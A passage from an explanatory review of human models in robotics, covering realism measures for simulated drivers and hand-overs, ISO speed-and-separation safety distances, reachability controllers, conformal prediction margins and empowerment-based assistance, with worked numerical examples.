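where v is the car's speed, v_max is the speed its driver would like, d is the gap to the car in front and d* is the gap the driver would like. The constant a is the car's maximum acceleration. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches v_max, and it brakes when the gap gets too small. The other two rule-based models, Gipps and Krauß, use different formulas for a safe speed. All three have the same rule for changing lanes, which weighs the driver's gain against the inconvenience to others.

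Three more models were neural networks trained on the recordings to predict accelerations. A basic network predicted a single response, a mixture network represented several possible responses, and an attention network also used recent movements. The last two sampled their accelerations at random.

The other six models simulated people handing over an object and were based on 1,281 recorded movements. Two were rule-based and moved the hand along a smooth straight line or part of an ellipse. A third, called a *dynamic movement primitive*, reproduced the shapes of recorded movements using equations like those for a spring. These three ignored the robot, while the remaining three were neural networks that reacted to the robot's hand.

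### How the study measured realism

Jiang and colleagues compared the simulated movements with the human ones after summarising each movement in three ways: hand-picked features such as speed and acceleration; the main directions of variation in the human data, found by *principal component analysis* (PCA); and the output of an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress recordings and reconstruct them.

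One of their measures, the *Fréchet distance*, compares averages and spreads. For a single feature it is

(μ_model − μ_human)² + (σ_model − σ_human)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The recorded drivers had a mean speed of 31.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 5.3. The mixture network's figures were 31.3 and 5.2, so its distance for speed alone is about 0.03. The figures for IDM were 28.1 and 2.6, which gives a distance of about 16. By this measure the mixture network is far more human-like, yet its crash rate was 49%, while IDM cars almost never crashed.

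Two other measures were *density*, which is high when many simulated movements fall close to real ones, and *coverage*, the share of real movements with a simulated one nearby. Two more compared how varied or novel the simulated movements were. For the hand-picked features, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated and human distributions. The table shows this divergence averaged over four driving features, where lower values count as more human-like.

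| Simulated drivers | Crash rate | Average divergence from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß | 0% | 0.29 |
| IDM | 0.06% | 0.31 |
| Basic network | 63% | 0.03 |
| Mixture network | 49% | 0.10 |
| Attention network | 45% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 0.05 |
| Random, with wider steering | 98% | 0.06 |

By this measure, cars that accelerate and steer at random are more human-like than any rule-based ones. The divergence compares each feature separately, regardless of when each value occurred. A car that brakes as often as people do will therefore score well, even if it brakes on an empty road and accelerates into traffic.

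### Which models trained the best robots?

The researchers trained a robot with each model three times, for 40,000 steps on the motorway and 100,000 in the handover task. They then tested every robot with a full set of simulated people based on recordings they had held back, and averaged its rewards. To judge a realism measure, they took the model it rated highest and calculated

regret = (best robot's reward − chosen robot's reward) / (best robot's reward − worst robot's reward)

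where the chosen robot is the one trained with that model. A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the best model for training, and 1 means that it picked the worst.

| Realism measure | Regret on the motorway | Regret in the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence of hand-picked features | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Divergence of acceleration alone | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, PCA | 0.85 | 1.00 |
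| Fréchet distance, autoencoder | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density, PCA | 0.01, but 0.85 in one setting | 0.07 |
| Density, autoencoder | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

On the motorway, the basic network scored best on average divergence, and it trained the best robot despite its 63% crash rate. In the handover, the dynamic movement primitive scored best, and its movements also looked human to the researchers, but it trained the worst of the six robots. The best handover robot had practised with the mixture network, whose hand movements were much jerkier than a person's.

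The ranges in the table come from changing technical settings. Resizing the autoencoder alone could change the motorway model selected by Fréchet distance from the best to one of the worst. A designer could not know which setting to trust without first training the robots.

Density with PCA came closest to being a useful guide, but this may be luck. At least three of the six handover models produced robots with a regret of 0.07 or less, so picking a model at random would have done as well at least half the time. With so many measures and settings, some were bound to look good in both tasks.

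The handover scores are also limited because the researchers generated the scored movements by pairing each simulated giver with replayed movements of a human taker. The scores therefore don't measure how the giver would respond to a robot that moves differently, and the robot has to learn from those responses.

### Why the wrong partner can be the better teacher

Training a robot with the same kind of driver it would meet in testing was not always best. A robot trained and tested among IDM drivers earned an average reward of 26.9. Robots trained with either of the other two rule-based models, or with any of the three neural networks, did better in the same test.

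Practising under test conditions may not produce the best robot, because training is limited and well-behaved drivers rarely create the situations in which a robot could learn to avoid a crash. With unlimited practice and a perfect learning method, the robot would find the best policy for those conditions.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 1,000 encounters on a real road, and a robot loses 100 points if it hasn't learned to handle it and 10 if it has. In 2,000 training encounters with perfectly lifelike drivers, the robot meets about two cut-ins and learns almost nothing from them, so on the road it loses an average of 0.10 points per encounter. Unruly simulated drivers might cut in once in 20 encounters, which gives the robot about 100 examples in the same amount of training. It learns the right response but becomes too cautious, and so loses 0.04 points in every encounter. Its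 average loss on the road is then 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 points, half as much as with the lifelike drivers.

With 100,000 practice encounters, the lifelike drivers would also provide about 100 cut-ins. The robot would learn to handle them without becoming too cautious, and its loss would fall to 0.01. If the unruly drivers were so wild that the robot learned to hang back everywhere, losing 0.20 per encounter, it would do worse than if it had never learned to handle cut-ins.

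Jiang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Robots trained among the orderly rule-based drivers generally did badly among the crash-prone networks, while robots trained among the networks coped fairly well with rule-based drivers. But difficulty alone didn't help, since the random drivers crashed most and trained poor robots. The researchers suggest that difficult behaviour has to be structured enough to learn from. The pattern was less clear in the handover, where both sides want the same outcome.

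Other experiments show that training with a partner that matches the test partner can still work best. In the cooking game, an agent that practised with the stand-in used for testing did better than one that practised with the other clone. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some cars directly among replayed human traffic. In tests with such traffic, those cars caused collisions 0.2–0.3% of the time, less often than any of the self-play cars, but they did worse when every car followed the same policy. The self-play training ran for 20 billion steps, compared with 40,000 on the Monash motorway, so the advantage of a mismatched partner may shrink as longer training becomes feasible.

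### No real people in the tests

The Monash study's main limitation is that it never tested its robots with real people. A robot that copes with eight kinds of simulated driver may have learned to exploit quirks those simulated drivers share. Real people would also adapt to the robot. In the cooking game, such adaptation was a likely reason the benefit of a human model shrank when real people replaced the stand-in.

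The motorway tests also favoured robots that had practised with crash-prone drivers. Each robot's score was an average over all eight kinds of driver, and the training versions of five kinds had crash rates of about 45% or more. This advantage may explain much of the overall ranking, but not the IDM result, because IDM drivers are orderly.

The handover task was very simplified, with both hands modelled as points moving through space. The robot succeeded if it got within 20 centimetres of the giver's hand. The experiment therefore didn't test gripping or letting go, and a jerky giver that trains a good robot in this simulation might be useless for training a real arm.

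The study therefore shows that common realism measures can fail to identify useful training partners. It doesn't show that unrealistic partners are generally better, or how large the effect would be with real people.

### What a prediction score is good for

Designers choosing between human models usually start by comparing how well each one predicts recorded behaviour. How much that score should count depends on what the model is for.

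Accuracy matters directly when a planner uses the model for forecasts, although a wrong forecast can occasionally help a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues tried their clone both as a practice partner and as the predictor inside a planner. Practising with the clone produced a better agent, despite the clone's faults. When the planner relied on the clone's predictions, the agent got stuck in loops, and the planner did well only when it had an exact model of its partner. A learner can become robust to a partner's oddities over thousands of games, whereas a planner acts directly on each forecast.

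A good score is a reason to try a model for training, but not enough to choose it. It is more reliable to train a robot briefly with each candidate and then test all the robots with people, or at least with models that none of them has practised with. Designers can also combine candidates. Carroll and colleagues and Strouse and colleagues both suggest adding human clones to a varied population, which could give a robot wide experience and expose it to some of the habits and tastes that self-play leaves out, such as cooking with tomatoes.

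Realism matters more in testing than in training, because a robot's score with simulated people is informative only if they react as real people would. Jiang and colleagues cite 2025 research in which changing the simulated road users changed how well self-driving planners appeared to perform. A team with only a few recordings of people may therefore do better to save most of them for testing and train mainly on varied artificial behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues used 30 minutes of recorded driving, which suggests that training may need little real data.

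## Can a robot be safe around people without knowing what they want?

A robot trained by any method may meet someone who does something unlike anything in its training. Factory engineers deal with this by leaving people's intentions out of the safety calculation. They assume a worker could start moving towards the robot at any moment and work out whether the robot could stop in time.

### The worker as a moving body

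Engineers call this method *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too small. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the calculation in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, ISO has since absorbed that specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot cells, and made the distance formula a binding part of it.

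*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula for the *protective separation distance* as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table applies it to a hypothetical robot arm that moves towards a worker at 1 m/s and takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
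| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them | 0.13 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.02 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.09 m |

More than half of the total comes from the person's assumed speed of 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety sensors, uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At 2 m/s, the total in the example rises to 1.25 metres.

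Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, tested the formula for NIST, the US standards agency, and gave guidance on choosing its inputs, which can greatly change the required distance. For example, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a top human speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With that robot's short reaction and stopping times, the person's share of the distance is 18 centimetres, compared with 37 centimetres at the usual walking speed.

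The formula doesn't include people's goals, but it makes one assumption about their behaviour, that nobody approaches faster than the chosen speed. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover 1.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds the example robot needs, which is more than the whole protective distance.

In practice, a robot usually slows down gradually as someone approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. The robot runs at full speed when the warning field is clear and stops when someone enters the protective field. In between, its speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance, so it runs at half speed when a worker is halfway between the two boundaries. The system also tracks where workers stand and uses heatmaps of their positions to propose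 a better layout of the fields. This is a good use for a record of behaviour, because the record can show where slowing down would reduce production most, while the rule for stopping still doesn't depend on a forecast.

The method needs a robot that can stop reliably, which is harder for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to the floor. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride. Engineers can therefore only use the longest time they have measured. The robot may also be walking towards the person, so its speed matters as well as theirs.

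The ISO (2025) standard excludes service robots and household products that the public can use, and does not cover the hazards of robots on mobile platforms. A delivery robot in a corridor therefore needs another basis for its safety.

### What the safety distance costs

The same calculation can give the highest speed a robot may use at a given distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, write it as

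v_max = √( v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C) ) − aT − v_h

where d is the current distance, v_h is the person's assumed speed, a is the robot's braking rate, T is its reaction time and C is here the smallest gap allowed. Their robot brakes at 2.5 m/s², reacts in 0.15 seconds and must keep a gap of 0.25 metres. With a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards them |
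|---|---|
| 0.49 m | 0 |
| 0.6 m | 0.13 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s |

The robot therefore barely moves all morning if a worker stands 0.6 metres away sorting parts, even though the worker has no intention of coming closer.

Parma and colleagues measured the effect in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, using recorded human movements. A robot that followed the standard rule averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. A second robot used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close they would get to each other while it braked, and it could leave its path to avoid them. It completed 994 laps, but its detours were so large that it risked hitting nearby equipment. A third version limited the detours, which reduced the average deviation from the path by 63%.

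The difference between 41 and 994 laps overstates how many laps a robot loses by assuming a constant approach, because the faster robot could also dodge. The faster robot's prediction also carries some risk, because it assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and relies on the 0.25-metre gap to absorb any error. A sudden reach could use up that gap, since a hand that accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² covers about 0.45 metres in the 0.55 seconds that this robot needs to react and stop from 1 m/s.

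Another option is to allow contact but make it harmless. Hartmann and colleagues describe how the new ISO standard limits force and pressure on 29 regions of the body. A robot that stays within these limits doesn't need to know what a worker wants either, but it usually has to be slow or light. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring to remain the better choice for fast work.

### States from which someone could force a collision

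A car on a motorway can't stop whenever another car comes within a few metres, so it needs a more precise test of danger. *Reachability analysis* provides one by calculating which situations can lead to which others, given the limits on how each party can move.

The simpler version works forwards in time. It finds every place the other driver could be after a few seconds, and the robot plans a path that avoids all of them. The backward version starts from collisions and finds every earlier situation in which the other driver could cause one, whatever the robot did. Engineers call these situations the *backward reachable set*.

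Suppose a robot car is driving at 10 m/s behind a driver going 8 m/s in the same lane, and both can brake at 5 m/s². If the driver brakes hard, they stop in 6.4 metres. A robot that plans to hold its speed for three seconds will travel 30 metres, so the forward test requires a gap of at least 23.6 metres. But the robot would also brake if it detected the driver braking. It would then stop in 10 metres, so a gap of 3.6 metres is enough, and the backward set contains only smaller gaps.

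Forward reachability makes a robot very cautious because the robot plans as though it will learn nothing more. In a crowd, this leads to the freezing robot problem. Backward reachability accounts for the robot's future reactions, so it rules out far fewer actions.

The calculation still assumes the worst about the person. Unlike most learned predictors, it therefore covers reactions to the robot that nobody has recorded, provided they stay within the assumed limits on speed, steering and braking.

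### A safety layer beneath a learned planner

Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) added this kind of calculation beneath the Stanford lane-swap planner in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. The planner still used its black-box predictor to choose a path about three times a second. A separate controller followed that path, updating the steering and acceleration 100 times a second, and departed from it only when a collision was becoming unavoidable.

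The controller uses a value, V(x), for every relative situation x of the two cars. V is roughly the smallest separation they would reach if the robot did everything it could to avoid a collision and the human did everything they could to cause one. A negative value means that the human could force a collision. When V falls to a small threshold (0.05 in the tests), the controller allows only robot actions u_R for which

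min over u_H of [ ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H) ] ≥ 0

Here f describes how the situation changes when the robot takes action u_R and the human takes action u_H, so the expression in brackets is the rate at which V changes. The condition means V must not fall, even if the human takes the worst possible action. Often, several robot actions satisfy this condition, and the controller picks the one that best follows the planned path. Earlier systems usually switched to the most evasive action and ignored the plan.

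The computation is too slow to do while the car is driving, so the researchers calculated V in advance for about ten million combinations of position, heading, speed and turning rate, and the car looked up the values. The advance calculation took around 70 hours. It grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed, since one more variable with nine possible values would multiply the number of combinations by nine.

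They tested the system on a full-size car travelling at about 8 m/s. For safety, the other car was virtual, and a person with a joystick sometimes steered it carelessly into the robot's path. The team compared three controllers:

| Controller | What it did when the other car swerved in |
|---|---|
| Follows the plan only | Did not react between planner updates |
| Switches to the most evasive action | Safest by the researchers' measure, but braked heavily and swerved far out of its lane |
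| Follows the plan within the safe set | Almost as safe as switching, and almost as smooth as following the plan |

A simulation also included a controller that predicted the other car would keep a constant velocity. When the other car curved into the robot's lane, the two collided. By the time the straight-line forecast had changed enough to matter, the robot could no longer avoid the crash.

The reachability controller did not meet its theoretical guarantee, because V fell below zero in every kind of test. A negative V means that a driver determined to crash could have hit the robot. It does not mean that the cars collided, since the human driver in the tests was careless and not trying to crash.

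The main cause was an error in the model of the robot, not of the human. The calculation assumed that the car could change its steering angle instantly, but turning the wheels from one extreme to the other takes about two seconds. In the braking example, a similar delay of half a second before the brakes work would carry the robot another 5 metres, increasing the safe gap from 3.6 metres to 8.6.

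A larger safety threshold would not have solved the problem. Two cars side by side at the start of the lane swap already had a V of about 0.5, and V could drop to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A threshold high enough to give the steering time to respond would have prevented the lane swap even with a considerate driver.

The controller was also too cautious because its model let the human's car change direction instantly, which no real car can do. The human could therefore make the robot swerve just by driving slightly off-centre in their own lane. In some trials the robot left the road, so the researchers added a virtual wall that it also had to avoid.

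Leung and colleagues also tested the controller with a real moving object, a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, which the robot tracked with its own sensors. The robot avoided the car at speeds of about 4 m/s, but the researchers call the result preliminary.

### Lowering confidence in a goal model

Most people are not trying to collide with a robot, so a robot that always guards against the worst case gives up a lot of useful movement. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) has the robot use a model of the person's goals when it fits their behaviour and become more cautious when it doesn't. The paper assumes noisy rationality, but treats β as a measure of how far the robot should trust its model rather than how rational the person is. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill the robot can't see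 is behaving sensibly, but will look irrational to the robot.

After each step, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about β, as it could for the person's reward weights. Suppose a person is 5 metres from a known goal and can take a one-metre step forwards, left, right or backwards. As in the paper's example, the value of a step is minus the sum of its length and the remaining distance to the goal. A step forwards is worth −(1 + 4) = −5, a step to either side about −6.1 and a step backwards −7. For simplicity, the robot considers only two values of β and initially gives the higher one a probability of 80%.

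| | High confidence (β = 3) | Low confidence (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the step | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a step to the left | 0.034 | 0.249 |
| Product | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| Belief after a step to the left | 0.36 | 0.64 |

One unexpected step has reduced the robot's confidence in the model from 80% to 36%. For a person in the same starting position, it would now predict a forward step with a probability of 50% instead of 80%. The probability of a step to the left would rise from 8% to 17%, and of a step backwards from 5% to 15%. The robot repeats this calculation over several future steps, so the area where it expects to find the person widens. If the person heads for the goal again, the area narrows.

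The full method uses about ten values of β and gradually gives less weight to old observations. The planner then rejects any point on its path where the probability of a collision is above 1%. To allow for wind and other disturbances, it also calculates the farthest the robot could stray from its plan.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. They compared their method, which adjusts β, with robots that kept β fixed at 10 or 0.05. When the person walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When the person had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model, the adaptive robot usually stayed further from the person and arrived sooner. When the person headed for a goal that was missing from the model, the adaptive robot stayed about as far away as the others did but arrived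 several seconds sooner.

The robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the adaptive one did, possibly because a low β describes someone who moves at random, which is very different from the worst case. After 16 one-metre steps in random directions, a person is typically about 4 metres from where they started, while someone who walks in a straight line is 16 metres away. A robot that predicts random movement can therefore be unprepared for a person who heads straight for a goal that isn't in its model.

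The method also makes the robot cautious only after it detects unexpected behaviour. That works for a detour lasting several seconds, but not for a sudden lunge when the robot is already close.

The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds. To save computing time, the planner estimates the collision risk for a whole path as the highest risk at any single moment. If each of ten moments carried an independent risk of 1%, the total risk would be almost 10%. The true figure would be lower because risks at neighbouring moments overlap heavily, but the planner's estimate is still optimistic. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. They also assume that people don't react to the robot. Their tests used replayed recordings of people walking, who therefore couldn't react to it.

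### People who pay the robot no attention

Sometimes the important question is whether a person will help to avoid a collision. A child may not notice a robot, and a pedestrian may assume that a self-driving car will always stop. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, add this to a goal model as a single yes-or-no variable, c. The model predicts that a person will minimise

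distance from the goal + effort + c · (penalty for being close to the robot)

with c = 1 for someone who takes care to avoid the robot and c = 0 for someone who does not.

The robot learns c from the person's movements. In the model, a person chooses among 25 velocities. Half the time they choose the best one, and otherwise they pick at random from all 25, so the best velocity has a probability of 52% and each of the others has 2%. If a careful person would turn aside and a careless one would walk straight on, seeing the person turn aside multiplies the odds that the person is careful by 26, which raises the probability from 50% to 96%.

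However, when the robot and the person are far apart, both kinds of person would walk straight on, so the robot can't tell which kind it has met. It can tell only once the person is close enough that a careful one would react, and by then it may have little time left, so it has to start out cautious.

Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tested the method with a small wheeled robot and a person whose paths crossed. The robot identified both kinds of behaviour. Measured by the sum of its squared distance from the goal over time, its path was 62% worse when the person was inattentive. If one person in ten were inattentive and the robot could recognise them immediately, its path would be about 6% worse on average, whereas a robot that treated everyone as inattentive would do 62% worse every time. This rough calculation shows why learning even one fact about a person can be worthwhile, though it relies on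 a single demonstration.

The method still requires the robot to know the person's goal. It also assumes that inattentive people will head for that goal, so it would be less suited to a child who runs back for a dropped toy. The researchers name heavy computation as the main obstacle to wider use. In their experiment, the robot planned only two steps ahead and replanned twice a second.

### A statistical margin around a black box

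With a black-box predictor, which has no β to lower, designers can instead measure how wrong the forecasts usually are and keep the robot that much further from people. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical technique, turns past errors into a margin with a known success rate. It works with any predictor, from a large neural network to a constant-velocity model.

The designer runs the finished predictor on n new encounters and records the largest error in each one, meaning the greatest distance between where the predictor placed the person and where they actually were. To be wrong in at most a share α of future encounters, the designer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

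k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

as the margin. With 99 encounters and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th error is 0.6 metres, the robot keeps at least 0.6 metres away from every predicted position, in addition to the room that both bodies need.

If the next encounter is of the same kind as the first 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it will be among the lowest 95 and therefore within the margin. This argument requires no assumptions about people's goals or the shape of the error distribution. The guarantee is the same for any predictor, though a less accurate one gets a wider margin.

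A predictor that is more accurate on average doesn't necessarily allow a narrower safety margin, because the margin depends on its worst errors. A network that is almost perfect for people who walk straight on, but badly wrong in one encounter out of ten, may force the robot to keep further away than a predictor that assumes constant velocity would.

The guarantee holds only on average over all encounters. Suppose nine people in ten are adults whose movements always stay within the margin, and the tenth is a child whose movements do so only half the time. The overall success rate is the guaranteed 95%, but the margin fails in half of the encounters with children. The designer can calculate a separate margin for children, but only if the robot can recognise them and there are enough recordings of them.

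Keeping failures rare also takes a lot of data. A success rate of 99% requires at least 99 recorded encounters, and one of 99.9% requires at least 999. To limit failures to one encounter in a million, the designer would need 999,999 recordings, and the margin would be the largest error among them. Not every failure leads to a collision, because the person may move away from the robot or the robot may replan in time. But a robot that meets 1,000 people a day with a 95% margin would average about 50 failures a day.

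### When the margin changes people's behaviour

The argument about rankings holds only if new encounters are of the same kind as the recorded ones. When people react to the robot, the margin can change how they behave and so break this condition, which is another case of covariate shift.

Suppose a robot stopped for everyone while the designer was collecting the 99 encounters. People walked past it in straight lines, which gave a margin of 0.6 metres. The robot now uses that margin to drive past people instead of stopping. Some of them step aside or hesitate as it approaches, and the predictor has never been tested on such reactions, so the margin may hold in far fewer than 95% of encounters.

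If the robot's new behaviour changes what happens in at most a share δ of encounters, the success rate is still at least

1 − α − δ

With α = 5% and δ = 10%, that is 85%. A designer can therefore keep the loss small by changing the robot's behaviour a little at a time and collecting new errors after each change. But δ is hard to know in advance, because it depends on how people will react to behaviour they haven't seen.

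Repeated measurements may not lead to one stable margin. With a wide margin, the robot keeps its distance, so people walk straight on and the errors are small. The designer then narrows the margin and the robot comes closer. People begin to dodge it, the errors grow, and the designer has to widen the margin again.

Another method adjusts the margin after every encounter. To aim for a 5% failure rate, the robot might widen its margin by 19 centimetres after each failure and narrow it by 1 centimetre after each success. The margin stays level only if there is one failure for every 19 successes. If the errors have an upper limit, the failure rate must approach 5% over time, however people react, because otherwise the margin would keep growing or shrinking. But the robot has to fail before it becomes more cautious, and the rule guarantees nothing about any particular encounter. The method is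 much better suited to failures that cause a brief inconvenience than to those that injure someone.

### When no action is completely safe

A designer can combine these methods because they deal with different risks. In ordinary encounters, a planner can use a learned predictor with a statistical margin to choose an efficient path, while a worst-case controller intervenes if the robot is about to lose its last way to avoid a collision. The Stanford car combined a planner and a controller in this way, but without a statistical margin. The controller doesn't use any estimate of what the other driver wants, so it remains just as safe when the predictor is wrong.

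In a crowd or heavy traffic, the robot may have no action that is safe against everything people could do. Someone could step in front of almost any moving car. Stopping does not always help, since a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. Leung and colleagues accept that absolute safety may be unrealistic on a crowded road, and suggest that the controller should then also account for how severe a collision would be, for example by using the speed at impact.

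Suppose a robot can pass someone at 0.2 m/s, with a 2% chance of touching them, or at 2 m/s, with a 0.5% chance. If it minimises only the probability of contact, it will choose the faster option. But impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 2 m/s would involve 100 times as much energy. Even though a collision is less likely at that speed, the expected impact energy is 25 times as high. The robot can make this comparison without knowing where the person is going, but the designer still has to decide how much delay to accept to reduce the risk.

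## Can a robot help someone without inferring their goal?

A robot can avoid a person by forecasting where they will go, or by assuming a limit on how fast they can move. Helping someone seems to require knowing their goal. A robot that fetches ingredients has to know what the cook is making, but the cook's actions so far may fit several recipes. Some researchers try to avoid having to infer the goal by having the robot make it easier for people to do whatever they might want.

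*AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals may wrongly infer B and open only that door. A robot that increases the person's control over where they end up opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because it is too small for the person, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

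### Measuring control in bits

The measure behind this idea is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the mutual information between a person's action, A, and a later state of the world, S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning the person's action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

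Suppose someone in a hallway is equally likely to turn left or right. If left leads to the kitchen and right to the office, the two outcomes are equally likely, so H(S′) is 1 bit. Knowing which way the person turned removes all the uncertainty, so H(S′ | A) is 0 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If a blocked door makes both turns lead to the kitchen, the outcome is certain and the empowerment is 0. A robot can bring the empowerment back to 1 bit by unblocking the door, without knowing which room the person prefers. If both doors are open but each turn leads to the wrong room 10% of the time, the empowerment is 0.53 bits.

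In the original definition, empowerment is the highest value across all the ways the person might choose between actions. *Effective empowerment* uses the person's actual behaviour instead. With both doors open, someone who turns left 90% of the time has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits. Someone who always turns left has none, although they could go right at any time.

Neither version includes a reward function for the person. The robot only needs to know, or learn from experience, what the person can do and what would happen next.

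### Trapped walkers and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues trained their robot by trial and error to maximise

R_task + c · (the person's empowerment)

where R_task covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts. In their first experiment, a simulated person on a grid headed for a goal but was trapped by blocks too heavy to move. The robot could move the blocks but could not see the goal. To estimate empowerment, it sampled 1,000 possible futures and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

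| Robot | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, true goal among two candidates | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, true goal not among two candidates | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |

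Goal inference worked better when the robot had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Otherwise, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, where a real person would probably have protested. The waiting gave the robot no new evidence, and neither of them did anything useful again.

Counting end states doesn't work when positions vary continuously, so for a study with real people, Du and colleagues simulated 10 random sequences of actions from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. This rough substitute is much faster, but it doesn't separate variation caused by chance from variation the person controls. If a faulty revolving door sent people into the kitchen or the office at random, their final positions would vary as much as with two working doors, even though they couldn't choose which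 room they entered.

Twenty people played *Lunar Lander*, the spacecraft game from the earlier research on inferring rewards, with a software copilot that could override their controls. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included the empowerment bonus, compared with 17% when it did not. The copilot trained with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, leaving the player to steer it to the pad. Players agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for the control it left them (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

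The copilot never saw the landing pad, but in training it earned points when the craft landed there. The study therefore shows that empowerment helps when added to a reward that already depends on the player's goal, but not that empowerment is enough by itself. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot just hovered and prevented the player from landing.

### Learning empowerment from experience

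Random simulations become less useful as the world gets more complicated, because they cover an ever smaller share of what could happen. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced them with neural networks that learn from recorded interaction. Their robot maximises effective empowerment, added up over time:

E[ Σ_t γ^t · I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t) ]

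Here a_t is the person's action in situation s_t, and s⁺ is a situation drawn from a random point in the future. The closer the discount rate γ is to 1, the further ahead s⁺ tends to be.

The networks learn three *representations*, which are lists of numbers:

- φ summarises the current situation, the robot's action and the person's action.
- φ′ summarises the situation and the robot's action, but leaves out the person's action.
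- ψ summarises a future situation.

Training uses a *contrastive* method. It adjusts the numbers so that φ and ψ match closely when the future situation really did follow, and poorly when it comes from a different moment in the recordings. It does the same for φ′ and ψ. The robot's reward for each step is then

(φ − φ′) · ψ

Apart from a constant, this equals the logarithm of how much more likely the future becomes once the person's action is known. In the hallway, knowing that someone turned left raises the probability that they reach the kitchen from 50% to 100%, so the reward is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. With the office blocked, the probability is 100% either way, so the reward is 0.

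Myers and colleagues first repeated the experiment with the trapped walker, using 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, their method learned more slowly than the earlier one but eventually did as well. With five or more, their method did significantly better, while the earlier one did worse than a robot that moved blocks at random.

They then tested it in *Overcooked*, the cooking game described earlier, with a simulated player made by behaviour cloning. The table shows average scores.

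| Kitchen | Learned empowerment | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

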